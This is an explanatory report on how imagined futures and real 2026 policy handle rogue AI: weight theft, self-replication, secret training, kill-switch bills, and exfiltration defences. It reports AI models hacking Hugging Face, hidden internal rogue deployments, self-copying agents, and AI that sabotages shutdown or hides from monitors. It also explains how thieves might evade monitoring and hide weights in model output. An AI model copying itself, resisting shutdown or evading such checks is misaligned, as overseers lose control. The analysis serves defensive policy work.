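# How imagined futures detect and stop stolen, copied or newly built rogue AI

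## What counts as a rogue AI, and what an enforcer has to do

A rogue AI is an AI system running outside the control of anyone entitled to control it. Someone may have stolen it from the company that made it, it may have copied itself onto machines its owner never meant it to use, or a group may have built it in secret. Fiction writers have long imagined enforcers who hunt such systems or keep them in check. In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) they are the Turing Police, and in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels they are Minds, AIs far more intelligent than people. More recently, forecasters have written step-by-step scenarios with dates, such as *AI 2027*, in which spies steal a leading company's model.

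The word "entitled" matters because a rogue AI may still be under someone's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, uses "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A stolen model controlled by a criminal gang does not fit that description. It still counts as a rogue AI, because the gang has no right to it and because an enforcer starting a search will often be unable to tell whether a person or the AI is in charge.

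Newspapers use "rogue" more loosely. The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue and hacked another tech* (2026) covers an incident that July in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The headline uses "went rogue" to mean that the models did something nobody had authorized. Whether they were also rogue in the stricter sense depends on whether OpenAI's staff knew what was running and could have stopped it.

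### Weights, chips and copies

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. To train a model, software runs enormous numbers of examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The result is a file of weights. Anyone with that file and suitable chips can run the model without the data, engineers or money that went into making it.

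Running a trained model to get answers or actions is called inference. Both training and inference need compute, meaning processing power, in practice mostly specialised chips, but inference can need far less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first and heaviest stage of training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. For inference, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran mid-sized models on one or two data-centre chips in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that smaller versions of some models fit on conventional servers. Running an agent (a model equipped with tools so that it can act) can also be cheap. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a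 study of how outsiders might detect uncontrolled AI, estimates that inference for a highly active agent costs around $75 a day.

So a method that reliably finds a hundred thousand chips may miss two. The largest models need more than two chips, and running thousands of copies at once takes a great deal of hardware, but a single copy of a useful model can run on hardware that fits in a cupboard.

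Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, alter and run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best of these open-weight models trail the best closed models by less than a year on common tests. A company that keeps the weights and sells access can watch how customers use the model, cut off an abuser, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) finds that a developer that publishes the weights loses all these powers over every downloaded copy. Websites can take the file down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can upload it elsewhere.

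An open-weight model run under its licence is not rogue. Such models do make an enforcer's work harder, because the enforcer has to pick out any unlawful copy from large numbers of lawful, unsupervised ones.

### Three origins and the traces they leave

Stealing a model means moving a large file out of a building or a network, which leaves a trace at the boundary. Security engineers use the term exfiltration when weights or other secrets leave the place where they are meant to stay, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) allows for either "a rogue human or AI" as the culprit. A model with 122 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 244 gigabytes, which is hard to send unnoticed but easy to carry out on a drive. An alarm at the boundary has to catch the transfer while it is happening, because nothing more crosses afterwards. According to the *International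 AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though the most skilled thieves may also be the hardest to detect.

An AI that copies itself leaves processes running where they should not be. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete working replica, with its weights, its code and the software it runs on, on other machines and without human supervision. An administrator might see chips busy with no job assigned to them, or a server making connections that nobody can account for. If the model was already open-weight, an alarm for stolen weights would not detect the copy. A rogue AI could also stay inside the company that owns it, using the company's chips and electricity behind its security. METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, studied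 the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Progress Report* (2026), it judged it plausible that agents already at work inside the developers could have set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating on their own without any human being aware of them, and that they had a motive for doing so.

Building a very capable model from scratch in secret leaves the largest and longest-lasting trace of all, because the builders must gather chips, electrical power and skilled staff and hold them together for months. They can leave a smaller trace by training an open-weight model a little further, or by distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Distillation copies much of the other model's ability without touching its weights, and researchers have tuned very capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. To catch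 it, an enforcer would have to notice a customer asking perhaps only a thousand questions. Techniques for spreading training over several smaller sites weaken the trace further.

One rogue may pass through more than one of these stages. For example, a thief might steal a model's weights and rent chips to run them, and some months later the model might copy itself onto machines the thief doesn't know about. An enforcer who missed the theft could still notice the rented chips.

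### Five questions

Anyone trying to find and stop a rogue AI, whether a police officer, a company's security team or another AI, has to answer five questions.

1. What gives the rogue away?
2. Who or what is watching for it?
3. How is it identified?
4. Who may act?
5. Can they reach every copy in time?

To detect a rogue AI, an enforcer needs a trace that innocent activity seldom produces. Bollinger and colleagues drew on interviews with 14 specialists in intelligence, cybersecurity and AI to list twelve observable traces, and graded each for how feasible it is to collect and how useful it is. Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task calls for scored high on both. Activity at an inhuman pace, such as days of unbroken programming, scored low on usefulness because it is easy to mimic. The interviewees said that a rogue agent's use of compute is, in practice, hard to tell apart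 from ordinary automated traffic.

A trace also needs an observer who can see it. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of detecting unexpected copying across cloud infrastructure as low for an observer with only public information, but high for a regulator with access to the providers' own records. The companies that hold such records are mostly not looking for dangerous AI, so the records mostly go unchecked for this purpose. The interviewees put the most trust in monitoring traffic to the few companies that sell access to the strongest models, since an agent that relies on that access has to contact them at every step. This would not catch an agent that runs its own weights on its own hardware, and Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders see less as agents move from the cloud to local machines.

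After noticing harm, an enforcer has to establish whether an AI caused it and, if so, which one. This is called attribution. When Hugging Face was attacked over the weekend of July 11, OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell the company that OpenAI's models were responsible (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*). Without attribution, an enforcer may raid the wrong building or blame the wrong country.

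An enforcer also needs the right to intervene. A cloud provider can usually suspend a customer under its own contract, while police will need a warrant, and neither has much authority over a server abroad. Monitoring can require legal authority too. Bollinger and colleagues use only open sources, partly because tapping providers' traffic would require different legal powers and a different kind of institution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest because the risks spread across borders and cannot be undone after release. That shared interest is a reason for governments to cooperate, but it does not authorize any of them to switch off a machine in another's territory.

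The last two requirements, speed and completeness, may be the hardest to meet. In a test against deliberately vulnerable machines, Air and colleagues started one open-weight model on one computer, and it copied itself to three more, across three continents, in under three hours. They conclude that there is no single point of containment and that someone has to disable every copy. Real targets would be harder to break into, but the conclusion holds for any agent that spreads.

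### Unexplained omniscience

In many stories the enforcer finds the rogue with no explanation of what signal gave it away or what sensor, informant or method picked that signal up. This report calls that unexplained omniscience. The term covers only gaps in detection. If a tripped alarm exposes the theft but nobody asks whether the agents may enter a foreign data centre, the gap is a legal one and the term doesn't apply.

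In an invented case that shows the difference, a small group runs a stolen copy of a company's model on twelve servers in a disused cold store outside a port town.

A good version of the story might go like this. The owner of a cold store closed it in spring, but the building still draws a steady 120 kilowatts day and night. The power company's meter records the load, and a clerk who looks for cannabis farms and illicit cryptocurrency mines reports it, not knowing that an AI is involved. Police get a warrant and find the servers, and technicians confirm that the weights file matches the AI company's original. Invoices on a desk lead to two more copies at a cloud provider, which suspends the account that afternoon. Another copy leaves the country on a drive in someone's luggage.

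All five questions have answers, and the answer to the last is that the enforcers failed. A sceptical reader can also dispute the details. A more careful group would have rented space in a busy data centre, where another 120 kilowatts would not stand out, and the clerk would have had nothing to report. That objection is possible only because the author specified a signal and who would notice it.

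In a bad version of this story, the government's own AI senses a foreign intelligence waking somewhere on the network and has its address within seconds. Agents cut the power to the cold store, and the threat is over. The story leaves out what the government's AI detected and through which instrument, and the word "superintelligent" makes those questions seem petty. A very capable system might well learn more from an electricity reading than a clerk would, perhaps by comparing it with shipping records and chip sales, but it would still need the reading. The story also assumes, without saying so, that the cold store held the only copy.

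Some stories only partly explain how the enforcer detects a rogue AI. A story that gives the enforcer cameras on every street names a sensor, but it still has to explain how footage of the rogue AI's building differed from footage of the building next door.

### Novels, forecasts and exercises

Imagined accounts of enforcement appear in novels and films, forecasting scenarios, and policy exercises, where officials and experts act out a crisis around a table. When an account leaves out a step of enforcement, the meaning of the omission depends on which type of source it comes from.

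A novelist can leave out how investigators found the right door, and the book may be no worse for it. The gap is evidence only of what the author thought readers would accept. A forecaster has to explain more, because a forecast is a causal account in which each event follows from earlier ones. Suppose a scenario has a government discover a secret training site in March, with no explanation. Everything dated April or later then depends on a step nobody has argued for, and readers should be less confident in those later events. The step remains an assumption until someone supplies a mechanism, though the forecaster may have had one in mind and cut it for length, so it is worth asking.

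In exercises, the organisers commonly tell the players at the start that a model has escaped. Such a game can show who claims the authority to act and how long they argue, but it offers no evidence about detection, because the players don't have to discover the escape themselves.

A novel with a well-specified sensor can be a better starting point for an engineer than a forecast without one, so none of this ranks the genres by usefulness. Whether a method would work has to be judged from real systems and incidents, and that evidence has changed quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written on evidence up to December 2025, judged that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for loss of control and could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication. The three-continent test followed in May 2026. In June, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that there was still no confirmed real-world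 loss-of-control incident against which to check their methods, and the attack on Hugging Face came less than three weeks later.

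## Human investigators, licences and built-in shutdown devices

In Gibson's *Neuromancer*, an international agency called the Turing Registry keeps a record of every lawful AI, limits how intelligent each may become and makes each carry a device that can destroy it. Its officers, commonly called the Turing Police, arrest people who help an AI get past its limits. In 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed measures that resemble parts of this system, including approval before release, inspectors and a duty to maintain an off switch.

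### Registration, the shotgun and the treaties

The AI at the centre of the novel, Wintermute, belongs to the family company Tessier-Ashpool and runs on hardware in Berne. It wants to merge with a second AI, Neuromancer, and become far more capable. To do so, it needs a person to speak a password that its builders made it unable to learn. Wintermute therefore works through a former soldier, Armitage, who hires a hacker, Case. A previous employer had crippled Case's nervous system, and a clinic in Chiba City, Japan, repairs it in exchange for technology from Wintermute.

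When the story opens, Wintermute is operating legally at a known location. The Registry gives each AI a Turing code, which can differ from the name the AI uses for itself. LitCharts, a publisher of study guides, gives the code of the AI Neuromancer as Rio. Case tells his partner Molly that even the smartest AIs are only as smart as the Turing Police allow. Gibson never explains how the officers measure an AI's intelligence.

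In *Neuromancer*, the Dixie Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker's mind, describes the shutdown device to Case. He says that every AI has "an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead", and that the Turing Police will wipe any AI the instant it starts working out how to make itself smarter (quoted in a review of the book, also titled *Neuromancer*, by The one-handed economist, 2025). The device presumably fires a pulse that ruins the AI's circuits.

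The officers' authority comes from treaties. One officer, Roland, tells Case that the treaties allow a great deal of flexibility, and adds, "And we create flexibility, in situations where it is required" (quoted in William Gibson Wiki, a fan encyclopedia). Roland's colleague Michèle can offer Case a choice between going to Switzerland as a minor figure in the trial of an AI and going to the merged cities of the American east coast to answer in court for a data theft and a riot that killed fourteen people.

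### How the officers find Case and lose him

Wintermute's surgical technique was so far ahead of ordinary practice that the clinic's owner applied for seven basic patents and acquired a controlling interest in three medical research consortiums. This was odd for the operator of an illegal clinic, and it drew the Registry's attention. According to the William Gibson Wiki, the officers followed Case's group to the American east coast, lost them, and found them again as they left for Istanbul. The officers worked out that the group had started a riot at the headquarters of Sense/Net, a media company. They asked the company to check its inventory, and it found that the Flatline recording was missing. The group was easy to trace in Istanbul because Molly had antagonised Armitage's contact in the secret police. The officers then tracked them to Freeside, a resort in orbit.

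Three officers, Michèle, Roland and Pierre, confront Case in his hotel room and charge him with "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence". As they walk him out, Wintermute takes control of a small aircraft and a gardening robot to attack the officers.

Online summaries disagree about how many of the officers die. In SuperSummary's *Neuromancer*, all three do, while LitCharts' *Neuromancer* describes only the deaths of Pierre and Roland, so a reader could suppose that Michèle survived. The novel supports the higher count, since the chapter ends with Case running and shouting that someone has killed them all. In *William Gibson*, a university study guide, Brians (2016) asks students whom Case is addressing, and the answer must be Wintermute.

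No other officers arrive in time. Case's group completes the job, the two AIs merge, and the merged AI deletes the Turing records along with all evidence of the group's crimes.

### What Gibson explains and what he leaves out

The detective work does well on most of the five questions. Innocent activity seldom produces such patents, and an investigator who reads patent filings and company registers could plausibly notice them. The officers then identify Wintermute by working back from the people it hired. They have legal authority in several countries and know where its hardware is. They fail on the last question because they arrive late and then escort their prisoner through a resort whose machines Wintermute can control.

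The officers follow people and money rather than inspecting code, as police do with any conspiracy. The method works because Wintermute needs accomplices and pays one of them too conspicuously. A real rogue AI might need far fewer accomplices. The model in Air and colleagues' test copied itself without human help, and spending $75 a day, Bollinger and colleagues' figure for a busy agent, would not stand out in anyone's accounts. Investigators have a better chance when a person is involved, such as a thief who has to rent servers or find buyers.

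The shotgun is much less plausible. To fire within an instant, it would need an automatic sensor that can tell when an AI has begun to improve itself, and Gibson gives no hint of what that sensor would measure. An AI whose owner has asked it to write better software may take the same steps as one trying to become smarter for its own ends. In the same speech, the Flatline admits that he can't see how anyone would distinguish the parent company's moves from the AI's own. So the shotgun is a case of unexplained omniscience, although we have only a character's word that it works. It exists to prevent events like the merger, yet it never fires, and Gibson doesn't explain why.

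It also depends on each AI running on a single machine where someone can mount the weapon, as Wintermute does in Berne. Destroying one computer that runs a current model would leave every other copy of the weights intact.

Pesce (2026), in *Turing Police*, sees the Registry emerging in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and the heads of two AI companies took proposals for a US-led governing coalition to a G7 meeting. Pesce expects governments to sort models into unregulated, regulated and restricted tiers, but doubts that the boundaries will hold, because the software around a model or combining it with another model can make it more capable. Pesce's example is a service that combined Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 and scored better on tests than Fable 5 alone. A registry that records each model's ability when it is first licensed would miss such gains.

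### The AI Kill Switch Act

The closest real counterpart to the shotgun is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The draft is dated 13 July, before the disclosure, but the incident gave the sponsors their best argument for the bill.

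The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at market cloud prices. A company has duties under it only if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. A company that trains a very capable model and keeps it for its own use could be exempt, as could a well-funded start-up that has yet to earn much. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to revise these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and could use the revisions to close such gaps.

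Companies covered by the definition would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also consider requiring milder measures matched to the severity of a risk. For example, a company might slow the model's output, reduce its compute, disable one ability, or move hospitals and power companies that depend on the model to an earlier version before switching off the current one.

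The government could order a company to act after determining that one of these "covered incidents" had occurred:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
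- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights, in each case without authorization.

These are far more specific than the Flatline's "smarter", and most don't require deaths or damage. But the last one has the problem he raised, because somebody has to establish which goals the operator intended. The third is also hard to use, because if the concealment works, nobody knows there is an incident to report.

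The bill relies mainly on the company, which must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Secretary could also demand documents and open investigations, but the bill creates no new detection system. Fifteen days is a reasonable time to write an accurate report but far too long if the system is copying itself, which took Air and colleagues' model only hours.

Once the government issues an order, the company must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and activity records, and confirm that it has complied, which officials then check. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million. At that maximum, a company at the $500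 million revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days.

The bill does not count incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, as METR's August investigation described, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the bill would not have covered the incident that made it urgent. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that agents inside another company's servers have left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so either argument could succeed.

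PRIA, an automated legislation tracker, lists the bill as H.R. 9917. In August, Lieu urged Congress to pass it before the end of the year. As of early December, it is not law. If this Congress ends in January without passing it, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

### Britain's proposal to shut down data centres

In May 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026). It would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State power to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs supported the amendment.

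The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that something has compromised an important network or information system, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result poses a catastrophic risk. The second condition covers AI acting "through autonomous or non-autonomous means", so officials could act without settling whether a person or the AI was in charge, which avoids the Flatline's problem. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and regularly rehearse a shutdown. The Secretary of State would report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order, and operators could apply to the High Court for relief when officials stepped in to enforce the rules.

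Placing the duty on the data centre has a clear advantage over the American approach, because an operator can cut the power to a tenant's servers whether the tenant is a licensed developer or a thief. But the amendment's definitions remove much of this advantage. An AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if someone makes it available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or to providers of essential services. A gang that runs a stolen model on rented servers to attack the electricity grid makes it available to neither group, since attacking the grid's operator does not give the operator access to the model. On a literal reading, the amendment's power would not apply. Deleting a few words from the definition could fix this.

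The text also differs from Sobel's account of it. Sobel told MPs that the power would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). The clause mentions superintelligent AI only among the dangers on which ministers must report every six months. A model still in training and not yet released to users would also not meet the definition of "used or deployed".

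MPs debated the amendment on 16 June. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, as ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reported. The government rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the same model remained available, or if someone developed it, elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This objection is strong if the worry is criminals using a model, since they can use it from another country, but weaker if the AI is attacking from a British data centre, where cutting the power would at least interrupt the attack while officials look for other copies.

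The government has since moved towards inspection, tabling its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. Detailed rules and consultation with industry would come later. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Unlike Gibson's officers, who had treaties behind them when they crossed a border, a British inspector at a laboratory in California with only a British statute would depend on the company to cooperate. The company might be quite willing to do so if it wanted to keep selling in Britain.

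### Approval, resident inspectors and emergency plans

Three broader proposals were before members of the US Congress in early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stricter state laws in place.

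Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to Gibson's licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The Kill Switch Act lacks resident evaluators, who wouldn't have to wait for a company's report. None of the three proposals is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with most of its measures taking 18 months to start.

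China's National Emergency Response Plan, which the Communist Party leadership and the State Council revised in 2025, includes AI security incidents among the events for which officials must prepare. The plan is in force, but it is an administrative document that organises the official response, not an AI statute with its own shutdown mechanism. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

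### Systems outside a developer's reach

All the American proposals work mainly through the developer. Suppose that thieves copy a model and run it on the twelve servers in the cold store from the earlier example. If the government orders the developer to stop inference, the developer can comply within minutes, but this cuts off its paying customers and leaves the stolen copy running. The Kill Switch Act allows orders only to a "covered entity", and the thieves do not qualify because they have no hosted service earning $500 million. A group that builds a model in secret would escape an order for the same reason. If the AI has copied itself onto strangers' machines, the developer can stop only the original.

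Heavier fines would not help, because people already hiding from the police will not come forward to pay them. An enforcer would have to find the servers and get whoever controls the building, power or network connection to act. The British amendment at least starts with the building, so it is unfortunate that its definition is narrow.

Supporters of developer duties can reasonably reply that the most dangerous systems usually begin inside a large, identifiable company, because few others can afford to train one. Ted Lieu made this point in August in his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), arguing that advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, were already hacking other companies without authorization. Wintermute also fits the pattern, since it was a registered AI on its owner's hardware when it began to plot. An off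 switch that works from the first day may stop such a system before it can be copied.

It may not work on the first day, though, even inside the company. A developer that runs its own model can step in at several layers, from a single customer's account down to the servers, and governments can use these layers too. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records a June debate in which Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, reminded MPs that the US government had withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Fable 5.

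The outer layers do not stop an agent already working inside the developer, because it has no customer account to suspend. To shut down a hidden deployment of the kind METR judged plausible, the company would need a complete list of the jobs on its chips and a way to stop them that the agents could not alter. A legal duty to "stop inference" works only if the company has both. The British amendment's rehearsals would be a sensible way to test this, particularly if the organisers hid an extra copy beforehand for staff to find.

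The reply also weakens over time. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, an ability that only a few regulated companies can offer now will be available within a year to anyone with suitable chips, and no developer will be able to switch it off.

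## Catching a theft of model weights

A developer cannot switch off a stolen copy of its model, so its best chance is to catch the thief while the weights are still being transferred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes such a theft in unusual detail. Within three months, two real companies had announced or reportedly adopted defences similar to those in the story.

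### The theft of Agent-2

In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the world in AI, about six months ahead of a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent. China has had spies inside OpenBrain for years. China's leaders assume that OpenBrain would notice the theft of a whole model and tighten its security, so they may get only one chance. In February 2027, they steal Agent-2, a model that can triple the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms.

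Early one morning, an AI agent that monitors OpenBrain's network traffic notices an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. The scenario therefore names both a signal (the transfer) and a sensor (the agent), but it doesn't describe the signs of a state operation that officials consider "unmistakable". It is also unclear how the agent noticed the transfer, because in a note on how the theft worked, the thieves either fool the live monitoring or switch it off. Perhaps the agent found the transfer afterwards, in the traffic records. That would fit the timing, because the thieves have an insider's credentials and finish in under two hours.

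The main story implies that the White House learns of the theft within hours. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement that sets out the numbers behind the scenario, allows up to a month. Dean started from a poll of ten people at a session on AI security, who gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would learn of such a theft in under a month. Dean raised that estimate slightly, reasoning that officials would by then be watching the company closely.

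The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team to prevent another theft, and retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. Neither step gets the model back. DeepCent runs its copy on a heavily guarded campus that is cut off from outside networks, and the attacks do little damage. By August, the company has trained the stolen model further and put it to work. OpenBrain protects its next model, Agent-3, better by closing many of its fastest outside connections. Stealing that model's roughly ten terabytes in a similar way would take more than three months.

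### Five levels of security

Dean measures security on a scale that RAND, an American research institute, published in a 2024 report on protecting model weights. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a company could expect to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Budget up to | Length of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | $1,000 | Several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or low-priority attempt | $10,000 | Several weeks |
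| 3 | Major criminal groups, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | $1 million | Several months |
| 4 | State-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | $10 million | About a year |
| 5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | $1 billion | Several years |

A level 3 operation might involve ten experienced people, while a level 5 operation might involve a thousand and have access to techniques years ahead of anything public. To reach a given level in Dean's more precise version of the scale, a company must have a 95% chance of stopping that level's attacker from stealing a leading model's weights within two months.

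By this standard, Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024, with Google perhaps at level 3, and expected the fictional OpenBrain to reach level 3 by the end of 2026. China's theft of the weights two months later is unsurprising because level 3 isn't designed to stop a state. OpenBrain needs most of 2027 and a lot of government help to reach level 5.

Specialists seem to share this pessimism. At a workshop on AI security in November 2024, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading model from an American company before 2030. Fifteen of them doubted that a government could bring an entire project to level 5 within six months, even with a budget of more than $100 billion. The group was small, and people who choose to attend such a workshop may be more worried than their colleagues elsewhere.

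### Why size can give a thief away

A leading model is a much larger file than most valuable secrets. Dean assumes a size of about two terabytes for the end of 2024. A thief with two months to steal it would have to send roughly 3 megabits every second, day and night (16 trillion bits over about 5.2 million seconds).

That is about as much as one video stream uses, and a data centre that serves millions of customers could easily overlook it. The size of the transfer exposes a thief in a hurry, but to stop a patient one, the company has to limit how much data can leave. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, calculated that if only one gigabyte a day could leave unchecked, two terabytes would take 2,000 days, or nearly five and a half years. Compressing the file would shorten the transfer, but the model would probably be obsolete long before the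 thief had all of it.

Karvonen proposes having a second language model read outgoing text and flag anything that doesn't resemble ordinary writing. The filter could make many mistakes and still work. If the company let through 100 megabytes of flagged text a day without checking it, a thief would need 20,000 days, about 55 years, to get the weights out that way.

None of this protects algorithmic secrets, the ideas and techniques that make a model better or cheaper to train. Dean assumes that the most important ideas from a month's research fit into ten kilobytes of text and that a thief who gets one kilobyte has done serious damage. Dean describes this as around a million times less data than the weights, but two terabytes of weights is two billion times one kilobyte. An employee can memorize that much text and leave the building without triggering any network alarm.

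The defence against this kind of theft is to let fewer people know the secrets. In Dean's scenario, the number of OpenBrain employees with broad access falls from 2,000 at the end of 2026 to 100 a year later. This is possible only because AI has taken over much of the research. Even so, one spy keeps passing secrets to Beijing until August 2027, when the government catches them by wiretapping employees. The ten people in Dean's poll put the chance of at least one spy or coerced person among 200 carefully chosen American researchers at 51%.

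### Limits that developers report using

Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data on 22 May 2025, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). They were among more than a hundred security measures that accompanied the release of its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the limits as preliminary. The company restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and its security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. It hopes eventually to set the limits so low that a thief who had broken into everything else would still struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed.

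OpenAI restricts which connections can exist, whereas Anthropic limits how much data can pass through them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July that OpenAI's internal systems now refused internet connections by default and that the company had physically isolated parts of its infrastructure from outside networks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, confirms that models run in restricted environments with outgoing connections limited by default. A company needs both kinds of limit, because a thief can misuse an approved connection.

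Both companies have also made it harder for one employee to act alone. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a second employee must approve any request for access to the weights, users of the most powerful accounts must log in every hour, and technical barriers guard against saving weights outside the company's storage. OpenAI also requires several people to approve access. Its staff can see only the projects they are cleared for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which cites the Financial Times.

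These measures would help against criminals, but neither company claims that they would stop an operation like the one in *AI 2027*. Anthropic designed its 2025 protections mainly against attackers who don't work for a state. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage of the company's policy that excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from the standard. The thieves who took Agent-2 relied on such an insider.

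A cap on outgoing data also has to leave room for the text sent to customers. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026), a post about a paper by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, estimates that OpenAI sends its customers about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. In the worst case, a cap just above ordinary traffic would therefore delay a thief by only about a day. The thief would have to use the entire connection, though, and customers would complain when they got no answers. A thief who could use a tenth of the connection without being noticed would need ten days.

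Training one model across several data centres also makes theft harder to catch. The centres have to exchange weights quickly, so very large files leave each building for legitimate reasons. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps these links open, with extra monitoring and encryption, because closing them would slow its research too much.

### Making the limit tighter

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) suggested compressing the company's answers before they leave the secure area. Text compresses much better than weights do, so the company could lower the cap on outgoing data without turning customers away. Greenblatt gave the idea about a 25% chance of cheaply guaranteeing that nobody could steal the weights without physically breaking into the data centre, and about a 60% chance of being useful even without a guarantee.

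Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues later tested how far compression could go. A language model can compress text by predicting each next word, since a word it expects takes very little data to record. With a small add-on trained for the subject, this method reduced real chatbot conversations to about 9% of their original size, which would lengthen the one-day delay to about eleven days. When the model was asked to rewrite its answers to mathematics and coding problems more briefly, they shrank to about 3% of their original size, which would make the delay roughly a month.

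Their most extreme method works like the game of twenty questions. A weaker model outside the secure area drafts an answer and then puts ten yes-or-no questions to the stronger model inside. Only the ten one-bit replies have to leave the secure area. When this works, a thief would need between eight months and four and a half years to smuggle out the weights. But it often fails. On harder tests, the weaker model closed only 7% to 38% of the gap between itself and the stronger one, and few customers would pay for the best model served this way.

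### Checking that answers hide nothing

A thief who controls the server might try to hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Often several tokens would be reasonable, so a tampered server could choose among them to encode the hidden data, and the answer would still read normally.

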